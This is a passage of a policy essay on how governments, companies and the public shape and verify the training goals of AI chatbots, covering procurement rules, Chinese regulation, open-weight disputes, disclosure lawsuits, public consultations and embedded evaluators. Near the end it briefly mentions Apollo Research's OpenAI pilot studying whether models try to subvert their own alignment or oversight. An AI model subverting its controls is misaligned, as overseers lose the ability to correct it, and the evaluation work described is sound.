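An agency that wants more assurance can ask what the developer did in pretraining and post-training that affects the model's accuracy, which responses its filters block, and how it tested for political bias. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. These are useful questions about training goals, but the answers go to the agency, not the public. The guidance also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. A vendor would probably argue that its reward functions are sensitive too.

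Contracts must make the requirements a condition of payment, so that an agency can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. Agencies also don't have to apply these rules to a model they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should still check that the model fits the principles. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

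The order covers only government purchases, so companies can still sell any model to other customers. However, a developer that wants federal customers may find it cheaper to change its main model than to maintain a separate one. The order is also less neutral than its principles, because it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology and names no conservative belief as a comparable problem. Two administrations could apply the same wording to the same model and disagree about whether it complies.

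### China's rules

China regulates chatbots much more directly than the United States does. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. The Measures also include rules that are less political, such as bans on discrimination and intellectual property infringement.

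In China, an AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it opens to the public. A 2024 technical standard describes how providers should test their data and models. They should reject a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, and the standard's list of harmful content includes political as well as criminal material. The finished model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. These percentages work as training goals because a developer whose model answers too many forbidden questions has to retrain it or filter its output.

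The Measures also require providers to write clear, specific labelling rules, train their labellers and check samples of their work. During an inspection, regulators can make a provider explain its labelling rules, its algorithms and the source, size and type of its training data. Neither the AI Act's documentation list nor any of the American laws mentions labelling instructions, so the Chinese government has an unusually explicit legal claim to records of training goals. The Chinese public can see that a service has registered, but not what its developer told the regulator.

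These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, including those that companies offer through an API. They do not cover organisations that develop models without offering them to the public there. A company that only published weights would therefore seem to be exempt, but a business that used those weights to run a public chatbot in China would have to comply.

In practice, the rules affect downloadable models too. DeepSeek runs a public chatbot in China and has little reason to train a separate, uncensored model for release abroad. This would help explain the political censorship that testers have found in downloaded copies. But the government cannot control what others do with the weights after release. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided.

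### The American dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, US officials considered regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology.

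SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, that is, of training K3 on the output of an Anthropic model.

On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). The companies argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and help defenders against cyberattacks. They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft. The list of signatories later grew to more than 200 organisations, including Google and OpenAI.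 OpenAI's signature was a little surprising, because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported two days before the letter that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a company statement, chief executive Dario Amodei denied ever having supported a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The letter claimed that wide access helps defenders, but he disputed this as a general rule. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defences against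 it could take years.

Critics suspected that such warnings were commercially motivated. Axios reported that the White House adviser David Sacks was among those who saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect large companies from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic sells access to closed models, although the tests Amodei proposed would also apply to Anthropic's models.

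The letter's signatories won the dispute, for the moment. On 4 August, the White House showed AI companies its framework for testing new models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* [White House AI review excludes American open-weight models] (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, and developers submit them voluntarily. An open-weight model could still face review later if it made a breakthrough. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

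Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List because of distillation. Congress was considering narrower measures. A House bill would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. The Senate's defence bill would bar the military from using models by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others, and any models substantially derived from them.

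None of the main proposals in this dispute would have required developers to document their training data or goals. Amodei's came closest, because he wanted tests for "alignment risks" as well as for cyber and biological ones, but testing a finished model does not document how it was trained. The letter called for public investment in shared datasets and claimed that open models increase transparency, as open-source software does, but its writers did not offer to publish the data or code behind their own models.

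Documentation could still become important if Congress passes the rule on derived models. A military contractor would then have to know whether a model was derived from Qwen or DeepSeek, including through distillation, which may leave no obvious sign in the weights. Many model cards do not include this information.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that it violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them.

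Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that American courts use three tests for compelled disclosure, and that the choice of test often decides the case:

| Test | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Uncertain |
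| *Zauderer*, for some commercial disclosures | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. Bernal considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people compare products, for example by checking whether a model's training included certain medical data. He applied the *Central Hudson* test and concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, though he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would.

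xAI appealed. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its argument that "consumer curiosity" is not a good enough reason to compel speech. At the hearing on 18 November, Popular AI reports, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Its ruling could affect much more than AB 2013, since legal experts told Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that it might undermine other disclosure laws, including future ones.

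Some free-speech advocates support California, including the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which filed a brief arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. That argument seems right for facts such as where a dataset came from, but it is harder to apply to training goals, which often involve contested ideas about harm and fairness.

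Two earlier decisions by the same appeals court suggest which disclosures a law might be able to require. In 2024, the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other topics chosen by the state, but suggested that a law could require them to publish their existing policies. It also blocked a law that made online services give opinions about the risks their products posed to children. By analogy, a law requiring a developer to publish its existing behaviour specification, labelling instructions and reward functions would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one requiring it to assess whether its model is biased.

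Some of the most useful information may be harder to require by law. In the Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues proposed, designers would explain their choices and predict what harm might follow. An American court might treat a law requiring such predictions as compelling opinion, even if it allowed one requiring disclosure of the reward code.

Trade secrets are a separate problem. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, points out in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that the law does not require companies to publish weights or source code. xAI replies that competitors could use even a partial account of its sources to learn what data to collect. This objection is fairly weak against summaries as general as OpenAI's, but it would be much stronger against a law that required companies to disclose full reward functions.

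### Whether oversight becomes political control

Governments that oversee training goals may use that power to impose their own politics. China does so openly in its rules, and the US purchasing order shows that an elected government can be tempted to do the same. Officials may not need an AI law to apply this pressure. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded internal records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

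One reply is for the law to require only publication, so that a regulator could punish a developer for a missing or false record but could not object to the goals in it. California's AB 2013 works roughly like this. xAI argued that the state was indirectly trying to influence its models' viewpoints, but Bernal found nothing in the law that suggested this. He acknowledged that some people might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, and thought customers were entitled to do so.

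The benefits of publishing records seem to outweigh the risk of giving hostile officials more to complain about, provided the law leaves officials little discretion over what to demand. Missouri's attorney general did not need a public record to make his demands. If a company had to publish dated versions of its labelling instructions, outsiders could also see whether it changed them after a politician complained.

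Another reply is to give supervision to a body that politicians do not control, but the United States offers weak examples. New York's new office belongs to a department whose head the governor appoints. Under the House bill, the FTC would write the rules. Congress designed it as an independent, bipartisan commission, but Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025. An independent regulator needs secure terms and funding, and even then the people who appoint its members can influence it.

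Courts are a more reliable check, at least on formal rules. xAI got a ruling on its request to block AB 2013 in about nine weeks. The court published its reasons, and xAI could appeal. Chinese courts cannot strike down the rule on core socialist values. American courts are a weaker check on purchasing conditions, because agencies have wide discretion over what they buy, and a company that changes its training to win a federal contract has little reason to sue.

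## How the public can take part in setting training goals

Disclosure laws give people information about a model's training but leave the choice of goals to the developer or, in China, partly to the government. The public can also take part in that choice if a developer asks people what principles its model should follow, a public institution builds the model itself, or a project works in the open so that outsiders can object before training ends.

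### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans to propose rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe it was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training then makes similar answers more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the choices of hired labellers.

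A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match it by race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

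The researchers then removed duplicate, offensive, unclear and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. Many models now work as agents that can send messages, so removing that statement today would be a choice about values.

To choose among the rest, the researchers grouped participants by how they voted. The software found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

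group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has about 86% support overall but scores only 0.60. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with has about the same overall support but scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would have been included.

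Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as training instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

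Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score from human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

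An Elo score summarises how often raters preferred one model to another. The 22-point difference in harmlessness means that raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution in about 53% of direct comparisons, so public input reduced harmlessness very little. The reduction in bias was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access.

The models also behaved differently on disputed subjects. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. The public model refused political opinion questions more often, so its answers were slightly less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, even though a representative sample had helped write its principles.

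Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution. They also didn't ask the public which principle should take priority when two conflict, and left that to the model.

The researchers chose the voting formula, the cut-off and the final wording, and Anthropic had no obligation to use the result in a product. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

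### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged specific answers instead of writing general rules. Roughly a third of them were in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants had to be able to read English but could give their explanations in their own language. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, most of which were meant to represent different opinions.

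The company then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A different model might interpret the Spec differently, so the 80% partly measures agreement with GPT-5.

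OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into amendments. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a model drafted the changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. However, no researcher could read the answers of a much larger group this closely.

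OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any subject for a broad or unspecified audience. It did not adopt two other changes that participants had supported. It kept its limits on political content tailored to particular people, citing the risk of mass targeting, and postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

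OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to rules with a higher authority level. It did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views, and its announcement includes no test of whether the amendments changed any model's answers.

The company has since used the same study to examine why people prefer one answer to another. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote many of the criteria and rated each one from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

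On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the full version includes a request for arguments on both sides and another for a clear, one-sided position, but the short version keeps only the first. On a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary, but the short version includes neither request.

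In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The short and long lists of criteria predicted the group's overall ranking about equally well, so a developer who only wants to predict what the average person prefers loses almost no accuracy by dropping minority views. If the developer used the short list as a reward function, it could train those views out of the model without deciding to.

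### Apertus, a publicly owned model

A public institution that trains its own model can accept public input without having to persuade a company to do so. Switzerland's Apertus is the most developed example. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS released it in September 2025, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The money came mainly from public sources. EPFL's *Apertus* lists funding from the ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, more than 10 million GPU-hours from CSCS, and contributions from Swisscom, a telecommunications company. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Olmo's developers used for their estimate, the computing alone would cost over $20 million.

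*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model released with its weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, evaluation tools and the scripts that rebuild its training data. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% in languages other than English. The licence is Apache 2.0, but anyone who downloads version 1.5 from Hugging Face must also share contact details and accept an acceptable use policy (Swiss AI, *Apertus v1.5 8B*). If that policy forbids particular uses, it could conflict with the Open Source AI Definition.

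#### The charter and the survey

The team wrote the Swiss AI Charter to guide the model's answers on controversial subjects, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. The charter has 11 articles, each with three to nine clauses. Article 10, for example, states that people must keep ultimate control over decisions and that the AI must not seek power or try to preserve itself.

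After drafting the charter, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, whom it recruited through the survey platform Prolific and an ETH laboratory. About 88% passed an attention check, so the results come from roughly 143 people. They read each article and said how far a chatbot should follow it:

| Article | Always or usually | Unsure | Usually not or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
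| Knowledge and reasoning standards | 96.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Resolving value conflicts | 92.5% | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Human agency | 91.3% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Professional competence boundaries | 88.1% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| Long-term orientation and sustainability | 86.0% | 9.7% | 4.3% |
| Average of all 11 articles | 90.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3%, excluding people who were unsure, and conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The survey supports the weaker conclusion that few residents object to these principles. Most people, in Switzerland or elsewhere, would agree that a chatbot should prevent harm and use verified facts. Respondents were not asked to choose between two versions of an article, add one of their own or judge answers from a model trained on the charter.

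In a second task, they ranked the articles by importance. They put knowledge and reasoning first and the article on resolving value conflicts among the least important. That article matters most on controversial subjects, the only subjects for which the team trained the model on the charter.

#### How a second model applies the charter

For ordinary prompts, the team used an existing reward model called Skywork, which its developers had trained on 26 million pairs of answers. For controversial prompts, it gave the full charter to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and told it to rate each answer from 1 to 9 without explaining why. The score is an average weighted by the probability p that Qwen gives to each number:

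score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 9 × p(9)

If Qwen gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the answer scores 7.4. Qwen then compares the five best answers in pairs to rank them more precisely. In training, an answer's reward depends on how it ranks against ten reference answers from an earlier version of Apertus. An answer that scores at least as high as eight of the ten gets a reward of 0.8.

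The team tested Qwen's scoring by making good answers progressively worse and checking that the scores fell. This shows whether Qwen can recognise a bad answer, but not whether it interprets neutrality as a Swiss citizen would. The charter is public, but Alibaba has not published the data used to train Qwen, which interprets the charter. If Qwen favours one side of a political dispute, Apertus could learn the same preference from its scores. Readers can at least find out which model scored the answers and repeat the process with another.

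Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the Apertus project, complains in his slides *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that a few people decide in private how most models behave. He also writes that the Apertus team trained the model's behaviour without direct human feedback, and that its charter reflects "our current view on how AI models ought to behave". A small group therefore wrote the rules for Apertus too, although it did so openly. In 2025 the team planned to invite other institutions and communities to help revise the charter.

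#### Version 1.5 and its use

The project released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The developers pretrained the smaller model on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion more. They also added image and audio input, an optional reasoning mode and a context window four times as long. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, reports in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the new version follows the charter more closely. The charter is now called the Apertus Charter, but the announcement mentions no public consultation on its text.

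Apertus is still well behind the leading open-weight models. A specialist interviewed in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Raschka, using a different measure, put the best open-weight model only 93 days behind. On the Apertus team's own benchmarks, the original 70-billion-parameter model scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that version 1.5 still lags behind other open-weight models at multi-step tasks.

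The Zurich agency Liip tested both versions of Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* reports that the average score rose from 3.73 to 3.99. In the same period, Liip replaced the commercial model in its main service with a newer one, and that service's score rose from 4.44 to 4.81. The questions were not the same, so small differences mean little, but Apertus clearly did not catch up with the commercial models.

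People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, though downloads do not measure how many people use it. The project's community lead knows of at least 70 deployments and over 100 models based on it. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate administrative documents, including sensitive ones. AI Singapore needed to know exactly what the training data contained, so it adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages. According to EPFL's announcement of version 1.5, the Basel news site Bajour uses it to search transcripts of the cantonal parliament. For these users, knowing what is in the model and keeping data on their own machines can matter more than a better benchmark score.

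### The case for public funding

Volunteers can maintain a software library with ordinary computers, but they cannot train a large model that way. Tan and colleagues, who want governments to fund what they call public AI, argue that open-source AI will therefore not spread control over the technology as open-source software did. Pretraining needs thousands of GPUs, running the model costs money every day, and companies do not share the user feedback that would help improve it. Safety testing also needs steady funding, which volunteer projects rarely have. A company that releases model weights can also stop releasing them at any time.

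Tan and colleagues propose publicly funding a model throughout its life, including post-training and hosting, and want accountable institutions such as universities, national laboratories or public utilities to run it. Public supercomputers have supported several open models, including BLOOM. But European governments divided their computing power among many national projects, and no project had enough to build a leading model.

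Money is also starting to come from outside national budgets. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes a public-interest organisation raising $2.5 billion over five years for an alternative to proprietary AI. The organisation's first prototype runs on Apertus.

The argument that public funding improves access is convincing, but public ownership does not by itself give citizens influence over training goals. Swiss taxpayers paid for Apertus, yet most had no more say over its charter than ChatGPT's users have over the Model Spec. A government could also use its funding to push for a model that gives answers it likes. Funding conditions could address both problems, for example by requiring a consultation before each major version and published reasons for any change to the charter.

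Public computing is limited too, and Apertus uses a significant share of Switzerland's capacity. Its community lead told Ibrahim that people disagree about this allocation. Researchers in medicine or climate science could reasonably ask why a chatbot should get priority over their work.

### Development in the open

Most developers of open models finish training before they release anything. Outsiders can then examine the developers' decisions but cannot change them without retraining the model. Some projects let people see and influence decisions earlier.

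BigScience, which trained BLOOM, involved more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations. The company Hugging Face coordinated it, and the French government subsidised its use of the Jean Zay supercomputer. Marin, a Stanford project, calls itself an open lab and makes its research visible from the first day. It works through GitHub, a site for collaborating on code. Someone who wants to change the project's code submits a pull request, which others can comment on before the maintainers accept or reject it. For instance, if a data filter would remove most text in a particular dialect, a speaker of that dialect could object before the model trains on the filtered data.

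Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They found that a small, selected group usually does the early work and that participation broadens after release, when others fine-tune, test and adapt the model. Companies ran some of the projects, while others were grassroots collaborations, with varying degrees of formal organisation.

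The public therefore has the least access when developers make the choices that are hardest to reverse, such as what goes into the pretraining data. The study draws on a few interviews, mostly one per project, so it cannot show how common each arrangement is. It also relies on developers' accounts of their own projects, and a volunteer whose proposal they rejected might describe the same project differently.

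Open development works well for finding mistakes, because anyone with the right skills can point one out. It works less well for finding out what the public wants, because the people who read pull requests are mostly programmers and researchers with spare time or an employer who pays them to contribute. The maintainers also still make the final decisions. A project could use open development to examine the code and a representative survey to choose between contested goals.

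### A say for the people who supply the data

People who write, photograph or record the material in a dataset could also have a say in its use. Most can currently only opt out, which works only if the developer respects the request. Schlag reports that honouring opt-outs removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data from Apertus's training material. Opting out lets a novelist keep her books out of a model, but gives her no influence over what the developer trains the model to do.

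*Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), written with the Open Source Initiative, proposes that communities manage data as a commons, with shared rules that can limit access. For example, they could set up a data trust, in which trustees manage the data on behalf of the people it came from, or a cooperative, in which contributors set the terms together. The paper also suggests ways to share the benefits with contributors, especially in poorer countries.

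In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a talk he gave with Kasia Odrozek, Baack presents the Mozilla Data Collective, a service Mozilla built that lets data providers choose who can use their data, for what purpose and on what terms. For instance, speakers of a minority language could license recordings for a translation model but not for advertising or surveillance.

Such conditions could give contributors some power over training goals if developers need their data. The only large collection of recordings in a language might give its speakers considerable bargaining power, while a single web page among 15 trillion tokens gives its author none. However, restricting data makes a model harder to study and reproduce. The model might still qualify as open source, because the Open Source AI Definition requires only a description of data that cannot be shared.

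### Whether public input has any real influence

How organisers chose participants for these exercises is a bigger problem than how many took part. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a whole country. But the Anthropic study left out people who knew nothing about generative AI, OpenAI required English, and the Swiss survey used people who had signed up for research. These filters exclude some people who may be affected by chatbots without choosing to use them.

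Sample size matters more for individual statements. In the Anthropic study, each of the 275 statements received at most 139 votes on average, with about 50 of those likely coming from the smaller opinion group. If 85% of those 50 people agreed, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, so chance could have decided which statements narrowly qualified. Collecting more votes per statement would fix this cheaply. Huang and colleagues also recommend more time for discussion, and organisers could go further with a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and debate for several days.

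Developers can also ignore the results. In their talk, Baack and Odrozek quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of ChatGPT's moral rules that "the person who can overrule these decisions is me". A company has some reason to keep a veto. Participants in OpenAI's study judged one conversation at a time and didn't consider what would happen if a campaign used the same permission to target millions of voters. But they might have changed their minds if OpenAI had explained this and asked again. A developer could promise in advance to adopt each result or publish its reasons for refusing within a fixed time. Both companies released their participants' data, so outsiders can at least see what they asked for.

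Majorities may also override minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. The objection is only partly fair, because the scoring formula gave the smaller opinion group considerable power to block a statement. But the formula does not protect a minority that the software fails to identify as a group, such as blind people spread across both opinion groups. The public constitution did include a principle on disability, but only because enough other people supported it.

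Blocking also has a drawback, because it removes the statements on which the groups disagree most. Few people would dispute most of the remaining principles, and the public gives no guidance on how the model should resolve conflicts. Asking people to choose between principles in difficult cases would produce less agreement but more useful instructions. OpenAI has instead suggested offering several sets of default behaviour that reflect different values.

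Users can retrain an open model to follow other goals. They may not even need to retrain it. The Apertus team recommends a system prompt that contains a summary of the charter, and anyone who runs the model can delete that prompt. Consultation still matters because many users will keep the defaults, and because a group that loses the argument can build its own version, as AI Singapore did for its languages. That freedom doesn't help people harmed by a retrained model, who had no part in choosing its new goals.

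## Who verifies the record, and what follows when it is false or missing

A developer can consult the public about a model's goals, publish a careful account of them and then train the model differently. To detect this, somebody has to compare the account with the training data, the reward code and the labelling instructions. Few developers publish all three, so an outsider usually needs the developer's permission to see them. An outsider who finds that the record is false usually has no power to do anything about it.

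### Who could check

| Who checks | Access to private records | Independence from the developer | Power to publish | Power to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can demand them | High, but politicians can put pressure on it | Limited by confidentiality rules | Fines and orders |
| Paid auditor | Set by contract | Low if the developer chooses and pays it | Usually needs the client's consent | None |
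| Evaluator placed inside the company | Can be deep, but the company grants it | Mixed, because the company can end the access | Yes, with redactions | None |
| Certifier of openness | Whatever the developer submits | Depends on who pays the fees | Yes | Can refuse or withdraw a mark |
| Researchers and journalists | Public material and leaks | Usually high | Yes | None |
| Employees | Whatever their job lets them see | Low, since they risk their careers | Limited by their contracts | None |

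Financial audits can go wrong when a company pays its own auditors. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditing has no comparable body.

Certifiers, by contrast, have little to take away from a developer whose record is false or missing. The Open Source Initiative doesn't certify models, and it doesn't own the term "open source". It tried to register the term as a trademark but failed in 1999 because the words were too descriptive. A new certifier could create its own mark. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma) argues that a single label hides too much, so the certifier could award separate marks for weights, code and data.

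Outside researchers can find serious problems in training data when it is public. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, an image dataset that many developers used. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Outside researchers could not have examined a company's private dataset in this way.

Employees can see private data but take a risk if they talk about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with losing equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. California's SB 53 now protects some employees of the largest developers, mainly when they report catastrophic risks. An engineer who reported a misleading training summary would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

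Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose records. Several authors sued Meta over its use of their books, and court filings unsealed in January 2025 showed that the company had downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library. Meta's papers on Llama 3 had not mentioned this. But a lawsuit takes years and uncovers only the records relevant to the claim.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

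In autumn 2026, two leading companies let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as training information, would help competitors.

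Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news story *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the METR team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks.

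OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as a pilot. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | On site for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls | How good OpenAI's own post-training alignment tests are |
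| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Company's control over publication | Redactions in preset categories | Redactions and requests for delay | Redactions and requests for delay |

Apollo's project comes closest to checking training goals. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists the project's four questions, one of which is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, reviewing OpenAI's tests. Reviewers could find those tests excellent without establishing what OpenAI rewarded in training.

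#### What METR found, and what it could publish

METR had tried this kind of access before Anthropic announced the agreement. From August to October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

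Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This right was much wider than the one Anthropic announced in October. The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

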